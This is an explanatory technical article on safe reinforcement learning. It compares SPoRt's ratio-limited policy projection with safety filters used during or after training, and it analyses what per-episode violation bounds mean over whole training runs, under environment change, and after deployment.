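The method would be hard to use in SPoRt's setting. Its filter needs a model, and Cao and Borrelli trained in simulation, where violations do no harm. During the first 90 of 300 training rounds, nearly every unfiltered test episode contained a violation. The policy also learned from an expert rather than by trial and error, so the results don't show what would happen if a task reward kept favouring unsafe actions. Cao and Borrelli call a filter during operation "a sensible fallback".

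Other methods aim to give the learned policy a better training signal while keeping the correction. In Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the controller, called AutoSafe, mixes the learned policy's action with that of a safe policy:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the risk in the current state. Suppose the learned policy proposes a turn of −0.9, the safe action is 0 and λ is 0.6. The robot then turns by −0.36. A proposal of −0.8 would produce a turn of −0.32, so the algorithm can distinguish the two proposals. The mixing also reduces the standard deviation of the executed action, in this example to 40 per cent of its original value.

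Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters in simulation, and they also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole. These claims are about the combined controller, which still includes the safe policy after training. Training does the least to make the learned policy safe where the risk is highest. With λ = 0.9, changing the learned policy's proposal by 0.1 changes the executed action by only 0.01, so even a very bad proposal has little effect on the reward. If an engineer then removed the safe policy, the robot would execute that proposal in full.

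## Is it better to train through the correction than to add it afterwards?

An engineer who keeps the correction on whenever the machine runs can either train the policy with the correction in place or train it without the correction and add it afterwards. The second option requires somewhere to train where violations do no harm, such as a simulator.

Training through the correction can work much better than adding it afterwards. Suppose the straight line to the goal crosses a hazard, and a safety filter replaces any action that would take the robot into it. A policy trained without the filter tries to drive straight ahead. Once the filter is added, it stops the robot at the edge of the hazard, and the robot stays there until it runs out of steps because the policy keeps choosing the same action. A policy trained with the filter gets no reward for standing at the edge, so it learns to drive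 around. Training with the filter makes little difference if a policy trained without it already keeps clear of the hazard, because the filter then rarely intervenes.

### SPoRt's two cases

Cloete and colleagues tested both approaches on the simulated robot. In Case 1, they trained a policy for speed alone and then projected it. In Case 2, they trained with Projected PPO, which applies the projection throughout training. Both cases used the same base policy. Case 1 used one learned policy for all values of the ratio limit α, while Case 2 used a new one for each value.

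They tested each deployed policy for 1,000 episodes, using the same random seeds for the actions in every test. The table gives the average number of steps in successful episodes. The "guaranteed bound" is ε_base α^T, which is known before the robot runs. The "test bound" is the upper bound calculated from the 1,000 test episodes.

| Ratio limit, α | Guaranteed bound | Steps, Case 1 | Steps, Case 2 | Test bound, Case 1 | Test bound, Case 2 |
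|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | 14.0 | 14.0 | about 2.5% | about 2.5% |
| 1.12 | 10% | 13.7 | 13.7 | about 2.5% | about 2.5% |
| 100 | none | 11.3 | 12.0 | much higher | about 2.5% |

At α = 1.12, the robot arrives 0.3 steps (2.1 per cent) sooner. If episode lengths had a standard deviation of two steps, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain is probably real. But it is small, and to get it the engineer has to accept a guaranteed bound of 10 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent.

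The gain is also the same in both cases. Such a tight limit keeps the deployed policy close to the base policy, and both learned policies push it towards sharper turns around the hazard. The experiment therefore found no benefit from training through the projection where the guarantee is meaningful.

The guaranteed bound reaches 100 per cent at about α = 1.25, and most of the improvement comes after that. Case 2 saves 2.0 steps in total (14.3 per cent), but only 0.3 at α = 1.12. Episode lengths in the two cases fall similarly until about α = 10. Beyond that, Case 2 levels off while Case 1 keeps getting faster, up to a gain of 19.3 per cent, and violates the safety requirement much more often. At α = 100, the average path in Case 1 crosses the hazard.

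Case 1's average of 11.3 steps makes it look better than it is, because the average excludes failed episodes. Runs in which the robot cuts across the hazard's edge count only if they succeed.

Cloete and colleagues conclude that Case 2 does better because the projected policy acts during training, so the learned policy comes to optimize the projected policy's performance. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

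### What a test bound of 2.5 per cent means

At α = 1, the deployed policy is the base policy, whose certificate is 0.9 per cent. Its test bound is higher, at about 2.5 per cent, because the test is smaller.

Cloete and colleagues state the confidence level β = 10⁻⁷ only for the base policy's certificate, but the test bounds are consistent with the same level. At that level, a bound of about 2.5 per cent corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 episodes. The base policy failed in about 0.45 per cent of its 10,000 certification episodes, so one would expect four or five failures in 1,000. At 95 per cent confidence, the same bound would require about 17 failures, far more than that rate predicts.

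At β = 10⁻⁷, even a test with no failures gives a bound of 1.6 per cent, so no policy, however safe, could have matched the base policy's certificate in these tests.

The failure counts are more informative. If Case 2 had four failures in 1,000 episodes at α = 100, its true violation probability would lie between about 0.1 and 1.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This would rule out a large increase over the base policy, but not a doubling. The probability would still be much lower than in Case 1, and lower than any bound the formula could have guaranteed.

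Cloete and colleagues report only the combined violation probability, which may also hide a change in the kind of failure. A robot that arrives sooner should have fewer late arrivals, so collisions could have become more common while the total stayed the same.

### Other explanations for the difference

The two cases differ in more than the projection.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Soft Actor-Critic | Projected PPO |
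| Starting point | trained separately | copy of the base policy |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Touching the hazard during training | no effect | ends the episode |
| Projection during training | off | on |

The hazard rule is probably the most important of these, because it gave only the Case 2 policies an incentive to avoid the hazard. A policy trained under that rule would have had the same incentive even with the projection switched off.

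The starting point works in the same direction, because Case 2 begins with a policy that already drives around the hazard and changes it in small steps. The algorithms also treat randomness differently. Soft Actor-Critic rewards randomness up to a target, which in Case 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 per action. Projected PPO had no such target, and its policies became less variable as α grew. A robot that steers more consistently can pass closer to the hazard without hitting it.

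This matters most at α = 100, where the cases differ most. The limit there is so loose that the robot can mostly take the actions the learned policy outputs, so the test compares two learned policies more than two ways of using a projection.

Isolating the effect of the projection would require a third case, trained with PPO from the base policy under Case 2's hazard rule, with the projection added only at the end. Cloete and colleagues didn't include one. They also used only one environment, with one goal and one hazard. They trained only one Case 2 policy for each ratio limit, so chance differences between training runs may also have affected the results.

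### A more controlled comparison with drones

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made a fairer comparison, although with a safety filter instead of a ratio limit. They trained every policy with PPO, tested them all with the same filter, and repeated each training run with five random seeds.

The filter uses a model of the drone. For each proposed action, it searches for a sequence of control inputs that keeps the drone within its limits over the next 20 steps and brings it to a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. The filter then executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. The calculation allows for a bounded error in the model.

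A simulated quadrotor had to follow a figure-eight path in five seconds, and earned more reward the closer it stayed to the path. The permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so the filter had to intervene against any policy that followed the path exactly.

In the full version of the method, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered the actions during training, subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only from states that the filter could keep safe. They compared this with ordinary training, with and without a fixed penalty for each violation, and added the filter for the final test.

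| Simulated drone, tested with the filter | Compared with ordinary training, no penalty | Compared with the best ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Return | up to 7.3% higher | up to 2.0% higher |
| Rate of change of the controls | up to 75% lower | up to 7.8% lower |

For the return, the best ordinary training used a penalty of 0.1 per violation. For the controls, it used a penalty of 1.

The second row measures *chattering*, in which a policy keeps proposing an unsafe action and the filter keeps correcting it, so the controls jump back and forth. A policy trained without the limits chatters badly when the filter is added. Training with a simple penalty for violations removes most of the chattering and closes most of the return gap.

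This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning about the limits at all, whether from the filter or a penalty. SPoRt's Case 1 resembles ordinary training without a penalty, the weaker of the two comparisons here. If collisions had ended the episode in Case 1, its disadvantage might have shrunk in the same way.

The full method combines three techniques that an engineer could use separately. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every combination and found that safe starting states alone significantly improved learning speed and final return. Penalizing corrections reduced chattering, and filtering the actions brought violations during training close to zero. All three together gave the best return, so the 7.3 per cent is not the effect of filtering alone.

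### Learning speed and real flights

The differences were larger during training. With the full method, 0.22 per cent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8 per cent in ordinary training without a penalty and 67.0 per cent with the penalty of 0.1. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits in the filter's calculation so that the calculation always had a solution.

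The filtered policies also needed less data. With filtered actions and safe starting states, they reached a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training. The full method needed 1.8 times fewer steps than even the fastest version of ordinary training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, because the filter has to solve an optimization problem. The extra computation isn't worthwhile in a fast simulator, but it may be on a real machine, where each step takes time and causes wear.

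Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew each policy five times on a real quadrotor and found the same pattern as in the simulation. Compared with ordinary training without a penalty, training through the filter raised the return by up to 20 per cent, and the controls changed up to 35 per cent less. Compared with ordinary training with a penalty, it raised the return by only 1.5 per cent, and the controls changed 7 per cent more.

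They suggest that the gain over unpenalized training was larger on the real drone because the filter changed the policy's behaviour more there. Their model of the real drone was less accurate, so the filter had to allow for larger errors. These policies had all learned in simulation, so the flights don't test training on the hardware.

### Why a filter need not cost any performance

Oh and colleagues prove that training with a perfect filter doesn't limit what a policy can learn in the long run. If an algorithm finds the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy and the filter together get as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety.

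The proof compares two ways of choosing an action. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a, and E for the average over next states s′. With the filter in place, the best value the policy can get from state s is:

max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E v(s′) ]

Without the filter, a policy that restricts itself to safe actions can get:

max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E v(s′) ]

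A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the policy can execute any safe action by proposing it and can never execute an unsafe one. The maximum over proposals and the maximum over safe actions therefore cover the same set of executed actions and are equal. Because this equality holds in every state and the discounted equations have only one solution, the best achievable returns are also equal.

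This holds only if the filter is perfect. An overcautious filter also blocks some safe actions that the best policy may need. If a filter keeps the robot half a metre from the hazard when ten centimetres would do, the robot has to take a longer route. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change.

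The theorem's "in the long run" guarantee applies only to an algorithm that converges to the best policy, and PPO with a neural network may not. The theorem also doesn't establish how long learning takes, and Markgraf and colleagues explain that action aliasing can leave the algorithm without a signal. Finally, the theorem doesn't compare training through the filter with adding it afterwards. It shows that a policy trained through a perfect filter can be as good as any safe policy, but a policy trained without the filter might be equally good once the filter is added.

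The same reasoning applies to SPoRt's projection, which turns every learned policy into a permitted one and leaves permitted policies unchanged. The best return achievable with the projection is therefore that of the best bell-curve policy within the ratio limit. But at α = 1.12, that policy is still close to the base policy.

### What the experiments with this theorem compared

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated car tasks in Safety Gymnasium. In one, the car drives to a goal among four pillars. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They used Soft Actor-Critic with two kinds of filter and five random seeds per method.

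The first filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car can stay safe. The second simulates what would happen if the car executed the proposed action and then followed a backup policy for up to 100 steps. It permits the action only if the simulated car stops safely. Training produced no violations with the second filter and some with the first, though fewer than with either unfiltered method.

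The final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a significantly higher return. In the goal task, it did not speed up learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the shortest path to the goal is often safe, so the filter has fewer useless attempts to prevent.

These results support the claim that filtering needn't reduce performance. They don't show that filtering from the start is better, because none of the experiments added a filter to a policy trained without one. The unfiltered version of Soft Actor-Critic also learned to avoid collisions, since a collision ended the episode.

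The filters needed a simulator. The backup policy trained for two million steps, while the task policies in the main comparison trained for only 100,000 or 150,000. The zero violations therefore apply to the second stage of training. The filter that looks ahead also needs a simulator at every step, so an engineer in SPoRt's setting couldn't use it.

### Learning the filter and the policy together

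FAITH's filter is a learned network. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a policy that learned through the filter and with one that didn't. They trained both with PPO, using three random seeds for each of two small simulated tasks.

In the first task, a point with limited acceleration moves along a line. It must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The second is a circle task for a car, from the same family as the one above.

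| Task | Training | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line | through the filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Point on a line | without the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Car on a circle | through the filter | 19.2 | 100% |
| Car on a circle | without the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |

For the point on a line, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the best safe controller, which has a return of −219.4. The controller trained through the filter came within 0.6 per cent of that return, while the one trained without the filter fell 5 per cent short.

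Adding the filter after training reduced performance slightly for the point and substantially for the car, probably because the nearest safe action is almost the best one in the point's task. A point with a target at 2 and a safety limit at 1 should get as close to 1 as it can, and the filter stops it roughly there. The car is rewarded for speed along a curve, so it gains little when the filter holds it back at a wall. It has to approach the wall differently, and it can learn to do so only if the filter corrects its actions during training.

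The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training through the filter, because FAITH learns its filter from the policy's data. A policy that trains without the filter proposes more unsafe actions, and Zhang and colleagues think the resulting data may have made a good filter harder to learn. The version with the filter added afterwards may therefore have had a worse filter as well as a less suitable policy. They also trained new policies through a finished filter, which worked about as well as learning both together. Adding that same filter to a policy trained without one would have been a better test.

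The humanoid experiments include a filter added afterwards, but it works differently from FAITH's. It uses a simplified model of the robot's motion to limit its walking velocity, while FAITH's network corrects the commands to all 29 joints. The table shows results for walking near a protected area, from 4,096 simulated episodes per controller. Safety here means no part of the robot enters the area.

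| Controller | Safe episodes | Unsafe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 804 | 2,428 |
| Velocity filter added afterwards, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2 | 2,182 |
| Velocity filter added afterwards, looser setting | 99.71% | 12 | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2 | 2,365 |

At the same level of safety, FAITH's return is 8 per cent higher than that of a filter added afterwards. But the filter achieves almost the same return if one accepts ten more unsafe episodes in 4,096. Whether that increase is small depends on what is in the protected area.

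After a hard push to the robot at the start of the episode, FAITH kept 85.5 per cent of episodes safe and the best velocity filter kept 84.5 per cent. With 4,096 episodes each, chance could explain that difference. FAITH's return was 31 per cent lower, partly because it is designed to let the robot fall over to keep it out of the protected area.

### Where the studies agree

Three of the four studies tested both policies trained with the correction and policies trained without it. The table shows how much training through the correction helped when every policy had the correction in the final test.

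| Experiment | What the other policy learned about safety | Same algorithm? | Effect of training through the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoRt's robot, α = 1.12 | nothing | no | no measurable difference |
| SPoRt's robot, α = 100 | nothing | no | 0.7 steps slower, far fewer violations |
| Simulated drone | nothing | yes | return up to 7.3% higher |
| Simulated drone | penalty for violations | yes | return up to 2.0% higher |
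| Real drone | nothing | yes | return up to 20% higher |
| Real drone | penalty for violations | yes | return up to 1.5% higher |
| Point on a line | nothing | yes | loss 4% smaller |
| Car on a circle | nothing | yes | return more than doubled |

Training through the correction did not make the deployed policy clearly worse overall in any of these experiments. It helps most when the task reward pushes the policy towards actions that the correction changes and the policy has learned nothing about safety in any other way. A policy trained with a penalty for violations loses only 1.5 to 2 per cent when the filter is added after training. SPoRt's result at α = 1.12 is consistent with this, since a ratio limit that tight leaves little for either kind of training to improve.

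The sizes of these effects aren't comparable. A filter leaves the policy unrestricted far from danger, whereas SPoRt's projection restricts it equally in every state, even on an empty floor. A drone that must follow a path outside its permitted space needs correction on every lap, while a robot heading for a goal may need none in many episodes. A 2 per cent higher tracking return is also a different kind of improvement from a 2 per cent faster arrival.

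An engineer usually can't choose among the methods by their returns, because she will have the prerequisites for only one or two of them. The drone's filter requires a model with a known error limit, Oh and colleagues' filters require a simulator, FAITH requires data that include violations, and SPoRt requires a tested base policy.

All four studies trained their policies in simulation, where the correction can be switched on during training or added afterwards. Switching it on during simulated training, as with the drones, lets the policy adapt to it without risking the machine. SPoRt's Case 1 left the projection off in the environment that stands in for the simulator, but the method does not require this. Without a simulator, the correction has to be on from the first step of training, whether or not that produces a better policy.

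## What does the guarantee cover over a whole training run?

SPoRt's bound applies to each episode separately. With a ratio limit of 1.12, every training episode has at most about a 10 per cent chance of breaking the safety requirement. The bound doesn't directly limit the number of violations in a whole run, so the engineer has to work that out from the number of episodes.

### One certificate for every update

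The base policy's certificate covers all of the roughly 234 versions of the deployed policy in a training run, because each respects the ratio limit. In about one episode in nine, an update arrives partway through, so the robot starts with one version and finishes with another. The bound still holds, because it multiplies the ratios step by step and each version respects the limit while it is in use. But if the certificate is wrong, the bounds for all the versions may be wrong.

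Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, get a reusable certificate by estimating the environment instead of testing a policy. For every state and action, their method collects samples of the next state and finds the ranges of transition probabilities compatible with them. It then calculates each policy's violation probability under the worst values in those ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the results hold for every policy at once, including one the algorithm chose after seeing the data.

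Unlike SPoRt's, that certificate can cover policies far from any base policy at a useful bound. But it requires a finite number of states and actions, and the ability to sample the result of any action in any state, including the dangerous ones. In a simulated test with a battery on a small power network, the method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials when it had 5,000 samples for each action in each state. Without a simulator, an engineer could rarely collect such data safely.

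### From one episode to 2,200

The robot's training run takes roughly 2,200 episodes. The expected number of violations is the sum of the episodes' violation probabilities, even if the episodes influence each other:

2,200 × 0.10 = 220

An engineer who accepts a bound of 10 per cent accepts up to 220 expected violations in one training run. The base policy's bound of 0.9 per cent would allow about 20 if the robot ran that policy throughout.

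These figures are upper limits, and the actual counts could be much lower. The base policy failed in about 0.45 per cent of its test episodes, which would mean about ten failures in 2,200 episodes. The tests of the deployed policy at α = 1.12 are consistent with a similar rate. If that rate held throughout training, the run would probably produce fewer violations than the 45 or so in the base policy's test. But the engineer can't know this before training, and the guarantee would still hold if there were 200 violations.

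The table shows what different bounds allow over 2,200 episodes. The last column gives the number of base-policy episodes, all without a failure, that would establish the bound for the base policy itself at β = 10⁻⁷.

| Bound per episode | Expected violations, at most | Chance of at least one, at most | Failure-free test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | almost 100% | 153 |
| 2% | 44 | almost 100% | 800 |
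| 0.9% | 20 | almost 100% | 1,800 |
| 0.16% | 3.5 | 97% | 10,000 |
| 0.0023% | 0.05 | 5% | 709,000 |

For some machines, even one violation is too many. Suppose the engineer wants the chance of any violation during the whole run to stay below 5 per cent. The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. It is therefore enough if each episode's violation probability is at most:

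0.05 / 2,200 = 0.000023

To certify the base policy at this level, she needs N failure-free episodes, where (1 − 0.000023)^N = 10⁻⁷. N is about 709,000, which at 30 seconds per episode means eight months of continuous testing, more than 300 times as long as the training run.

That is for α = 1, when the deployed policy is the base policy and can't improve. A ratio limit of 1.12 multiplies the bound by 10.8, so the test would need about 7.7 million episodes and take more than seven years.

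At 95 per cent confidence, somewhat fewer episodes are enough (132,000 for α = 1), but the certificate then has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The union bound contributes little to the large numbers, because an exact calculation for independent episodes raises the permitted probability by less than 3 per cent.

The base policy would also need a true violation probability of about one in a million to have even a 50 per cent chance of completing 709,000 episodes without a failure. SPoRt is therefore suitable for machines that can survive some failures during training, but it can't in practice guarantee a training run without failures.

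### Safety "throughout learning"

Other methods offer guarantees for all episodes at once. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that "maintains safety throughout the learning process". It draws many possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below a limit in all of them. The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost in the real environment then stays below the limit in every training episode. A single episode can still exceed the limit, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

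The limit still applies to an average within each episode. If a violation counts as 1 and ends the episode, a limit of 0.1 allows a violation in one episode out of ten. Over 2,200 episodes, that is 220 expected violations, the same as with SPoRt.

Vignola and colleagues also need prior knowledge of the environment, including at least one policy that would be safe under every model they consider possible at the start. They initialized a version of the algorithm with recorded driving data and tested it on a real remote-controlled race car. The car stayed within a limit on the kinetic energy it lost in collisions with an obstacle, and it improved on its initial policy. However, this version used neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply.

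### When the environment changes

SPoRt's bound assumes that actions have the same effects during training as they did when the base policy was tested. On a real machine, wear can break this assumption. A robot whose tyres lose grip over 10,000 test episodes starts training with less grip than it had on average during the test. The new policy may also wear the tyres faster if it takes sharper turns.

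People and other machines are part of the environment too. If a pedestrian steps aside whenever the robot approaches, and did the same during the test, the bound covers that behavior. If pedestrians gradually learn to trust the robot and stop stepping aside, the environment has changed.

The starting states must also come from the same distribution as in the test. This condition can fail if a new user starts the robot in places that were rare in the test. It can also fail if the robot starts each episode where the last one ended, because a new policy ends its episodes in different places. The engineer therefore needs a reset that doesn't depend on the policy. Vignola and colleagues, whose method also works in episodes, call manual resets difficult to implement in practice. The reset isn't part of any episode, so SPoRt's bound doesn't cover a collision on the way back to the start.

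The theorem by Cloete and colleagues allows for limited changes in the starting states as well as in the effects of actions. Let α₀ be the most by which any starting state has become more likely. For each later step t, let α_t be the most by which any combination of action and next state has become more likely, given the current state. The bound is then:

ε_base × α₀ × α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T

Suppose one test episode in ten started close to the hazard, and a new user starts the robot there three times in ten. Then α₀ is 3, and the base policy's bound rises from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent. Its actual failure rate would also triple if all its failures were in episodes that started close to the hazard. If the new user starts the robot somewhere it never starts under the test conditions, α₀ is infinite and there is no bound.

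Each α_t covers the combined change in the policy and the environment, so an engineer who allows for change in one can allow less change in the other. The table shows the ratio limit that remains for the policy if she still wants a bound of 10 per cent.

| Change since the test | Factor over 21 steps | Ratio limit left for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.12 |
| Some starting states twice as likely | 2 | 1.09 |
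| Some next states 1.05 times as likely at every step | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| Both of these changes | 5.6 | 1.03 |
| Some next states 1.12 times as likely at every step | 10.8 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the change in the environment uses up the whole allowance, and the robot can only run the base policy.

The engineer would probably struggle to get these factors. She could count starting positions, but she couldn't measure how worn tyres affect every possible next state. After a large change, she would probably do better to test the base policy again.

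Failures during training can also show that an assumption is wrong. If the engineer sees ten or more failures in the first 30 episodes, she should conclude that some assumption has failed, because the chance of that many would be less than one in 1,000 if the 10 per cent bound held. A smaller problem can leave the robot within the bound. For example, if the violation probability rises from 0.45 per cent to 5 per cent, the robot fails 11 times as often but still meets the bound, so she should also compare the failures with the base policy's observed rate.

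### Test episodes that share their conditions

The certificate counts every test episode as independent evidence. Suppose the engineer runs 500 episodes a day for 20 days, and the robot's sensors work badly in bright sunlight. Episodes on the same day share the same weather. If none of the 20 days is sunny, the 10,000 episodes contain no evidence about sunny days.

Even if the 20 days are a fair sample of the weather, the lack of sunshine on all of them shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that at most 14 per cent of days are sunny. If the robot fails on every sunny day, its true violation probability could be as high as 14 per cent, despite a certificate based on 10,000 episodes. Spreading the same number of episodes over more days, floors and robots would make the test more informative.

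The engineer also has to treat the test episodes the same way she will treat the later ones. If someone catches the robot just before a collision, the episode counts as a failure. She should choose the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the failure count looks good makes the certificate too optimistic.

### Steps outside the ratio limit

The ratio limit has to hold at every step, in every state the robot reaches. Small numerical errors raise the bound only slightly. If the solver exceeds the limit by 0.1 per cent at each of 21 steps, the bound rises from 10 to about 10.2 per cent.

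Skipping the projection is far more serious. In the turning example from the first section, the learned policy without its projection makes some turns up to three times as likely as the base policy does. Skipping the projection at one such step in an episode raises the bound from about 10 to 26 per cent, and skipping it at three raises the bound above 100 per cent.

Other changes can break the limit even if the projection stays the same. The base policy in the calculation has to be the one the engineer tested, with the same network and sensor processing. The bound also doesn't cover what happens after a human operator takes over the controls, because the ratio limit doesn't apply to the operator's actions.

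The limit on steps matters for the same reason. If the robot hasn't reached the goal after step 21, the episode already counts as a violation, but the robot is still on the floor. The bound doesn't cover any collision that follows if it keeps driving, so the engineer needs a safe way to stop it.

### Harm that the requirement leaves out

The bound applies only to the event the engineer defined. The robot's requirement covers one hazard, so a collision with anything else doesn't count, as long as the robot reaches the goal in time. The requirement also doesn't depend on how hard the robot hits the hazard. Training for speed could make collisions more severe without making them more frequent.

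The requirement also treats a late arrival like a collision, so all 220 permitted violations could be collisions. The engineer can bound collisions separately without any new tests, because the factor α^T applies to any event that can happen within an episode. If none of the 10,000 test episodes included a collision, the base policy's bound for collisions alone would be 0.16 per cent. With α = 1.12, that bound would rise to 1.7 per cent, or at most 38 expected collisions in the training run.

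She could use the same recordings for several other requirements, such as a limit on impact speed. At β = 10⁻⁷, this adds very little risk of a wrong certificate. These certificates cannot cover harm that builds up over many episodes, such as damage to the floor.

### After training

Running the learned policy directly after training would void the certificate, though an engineer may want to do so because the policy no longer needs to explore. In their talk, Cloete and colleagues say that the agent should always sample from the projected policy, both in training and in later use.

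If the projection stays on, the 10 per cent bound still applies to each episode, and the expected violations keep adding up. A robot that makes 100 trips a day could average up to ten violations a day.

The engineer can usually get a better bound by testing the final deployed policy. This policy no longer changes, so she can certify it in the same way as the base policy, without the factor α^T. The table gives typical results if its true violation probability is 0.45 per cent, the same as the base policy's observed rate.

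| Fresh episodes | Time at 30 seconds each | Failures | Bound at β = 10⁻⁷ | Bound at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 4 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 45 | 0.90% | 0.58% |
| 100,000 | 5 weeks | 450 | 0.57% | 0.49% |

Eight hours of testing would therefore reduce the certified bound from 10 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Matching the base policy's original certificate would take another 10,000 episodes. The 10 per cent bound still applies during these tests, so the expected number of violations in the first 1,000 episodes is at most 100. No such limit would apply if the learned policy were tested without its projection.

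The episodes used to test the final policy have to be new, because the training episodes came from many policies and the algorithm used them to shape the final one. Lu and Yi also test on new episodes in a version of their method that doesn't estimate the environment. After training, they run the candidate policy in these episodes and accept it only if its estimated violation probability, plus a safety margin, is below the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

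Their rule for the number of test episodes is expensive when failures are rare. For a single requirement, it is:

M = 2 ln(2/ζ) / ρ²

Here ζ is the accepted chance of error and the safety margin is ρ/2. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes required. With ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the rule requires about 74,000 episodes. With the binomial formula that Cloete and colleagues use, about 1,000 episodes with four failures are enough to show, at the same confidence, that a violation probability is below 1 per cent.

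If the test gives a worse bound than the one from the ratio limit, the engineer can keep the old bound, which is still valid. She could also test several candidates and pick the best, but each test raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. With five candidates at 95 per cent confidence, that chance could reach 23 per cent.

A deployed policy that has been tested could also serve as the base policy for another round of training. The ratio limit would then apply relative to the new policy, so the robot could move further from its original behaviour than one round allows. Each round would need its own test of perhaps 10,000 episodes, and at α = 1.12 one round gained the robot only 0.3 steps. Each round would also leave less room for change, because the deployed policy is always less random than its base policy. If each round reduced the standard deviation by 5 per cent, about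 60 per cent of the original would remain after ten rounds. Cloete and colleagues report no experiments with repeated rounds.

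## Are there better ways to limit or correct the deployed policy?

SPoRt's bound is loose because it assumes every violating episode has become as likely as the ratio limit permits. Several methods from 2026 use data instead of this worst-case assumption, and most of them let the robot move further from its original behaviour. However, these methods usually need a model of the environment or give a weaker guarantee. Conformal Policy Control is the only one that works without a model, but its experiments don't include a robot whose actions affect its later states.

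### Choosing the ratio limit from recorded failures

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) also keeps the deployed policy close to a base policy by limiting how much more likely any action can become, but it sets the limit from the base policy's recorded outcomes. In this setting, the agent sees a context x, such as a question, takes one action a, such as an answer, and receives a loss ℓ. For a safety requirement, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The engineer states a *risk tolerance*, the highest expected loss she will accept.

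The method relies on importance sampling, the technique that PPO uses to reuse data from an older policy:

E_task[ℓ] = E_base[ (π_task(a|x) / π_base(a|x)) × ℓ ]

The left side is the learned policy's expected loss, which nobody has measured. The right side is a weighted average over the base policy's records.

Suppose a base policy drives fast half the time and fails in 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts. The learned policy would drive fast 90 per cent of the time, so each fast attempt counts 1.8 times and each slow one 0.2 times. The learned policy's estimated failure rate is 1.8 per cent if all ten failures happened in fast attempts, and 0.2 per cent if they all happened in slow ones. A worst-case factor like SPoRt's would give 1.8 per cent in both cases.

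The deployed policy is a capped version of the learned one:

π_proj(a|x) ∝ min( π_task(a|x), cap × π_base(a|x) )

The computer then scales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because the scaling comes after the capping, the cap can be below 1 and is not the same number as SPoRt's ratio limit. The table continues the example, with all ten failures among the fast attempts.

| Cap | Deployed policy drives fast | Ratio to the base policy | Adjusted risk |
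|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.10% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.46% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.43 | 1.57% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 1.71 | 1.88% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 1.80 | 1.98% |

The adjusted risk is the weighted failure rate after adding one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. This record accounts for the next action, whose outcome is still unknown.

The computer starts with the smallest cap, which gives the base policy, and raises it until the adjusted risk exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5 per cent, this first happens at a cap of 0.5, so the computer keeps 0.4.

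The direction of the search matters when the risk doesn't rise steadily with the cap. By chance, the estimated risk for a large cap may fall below the tolerance even though the estimates for smaller caps exceed it. Picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe will tend to select such an underestimate. A search that starts from the smallest cap avoids this because it stops at the first cap whose estimate exceeds the tolerance.

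### What the calibration guarantees

*Conformal* methods use recorded errors to set a threshold that will work for the next case. An earlier one, conformal risk control, requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any record. Prinster and colleagues drop this requirement. Their generalised version picks the most aggressive setting for which that setting and all safer ones meet the tolerance on the adjusted records, and they prove that:

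expected loss ≤ tolerance + K × ε

K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting. The instability, ε, is the average change in the chosen setting when one record is swapped for another.

With policies, the setting is the cap, and the loss from an action doesn't depend on it. The bound becomes:

expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε is now the average relative change in the cap. The engineer doesn't need to know how smoothly the environment behaves, because the form of the capped policy provides the smoothness the proof requires.

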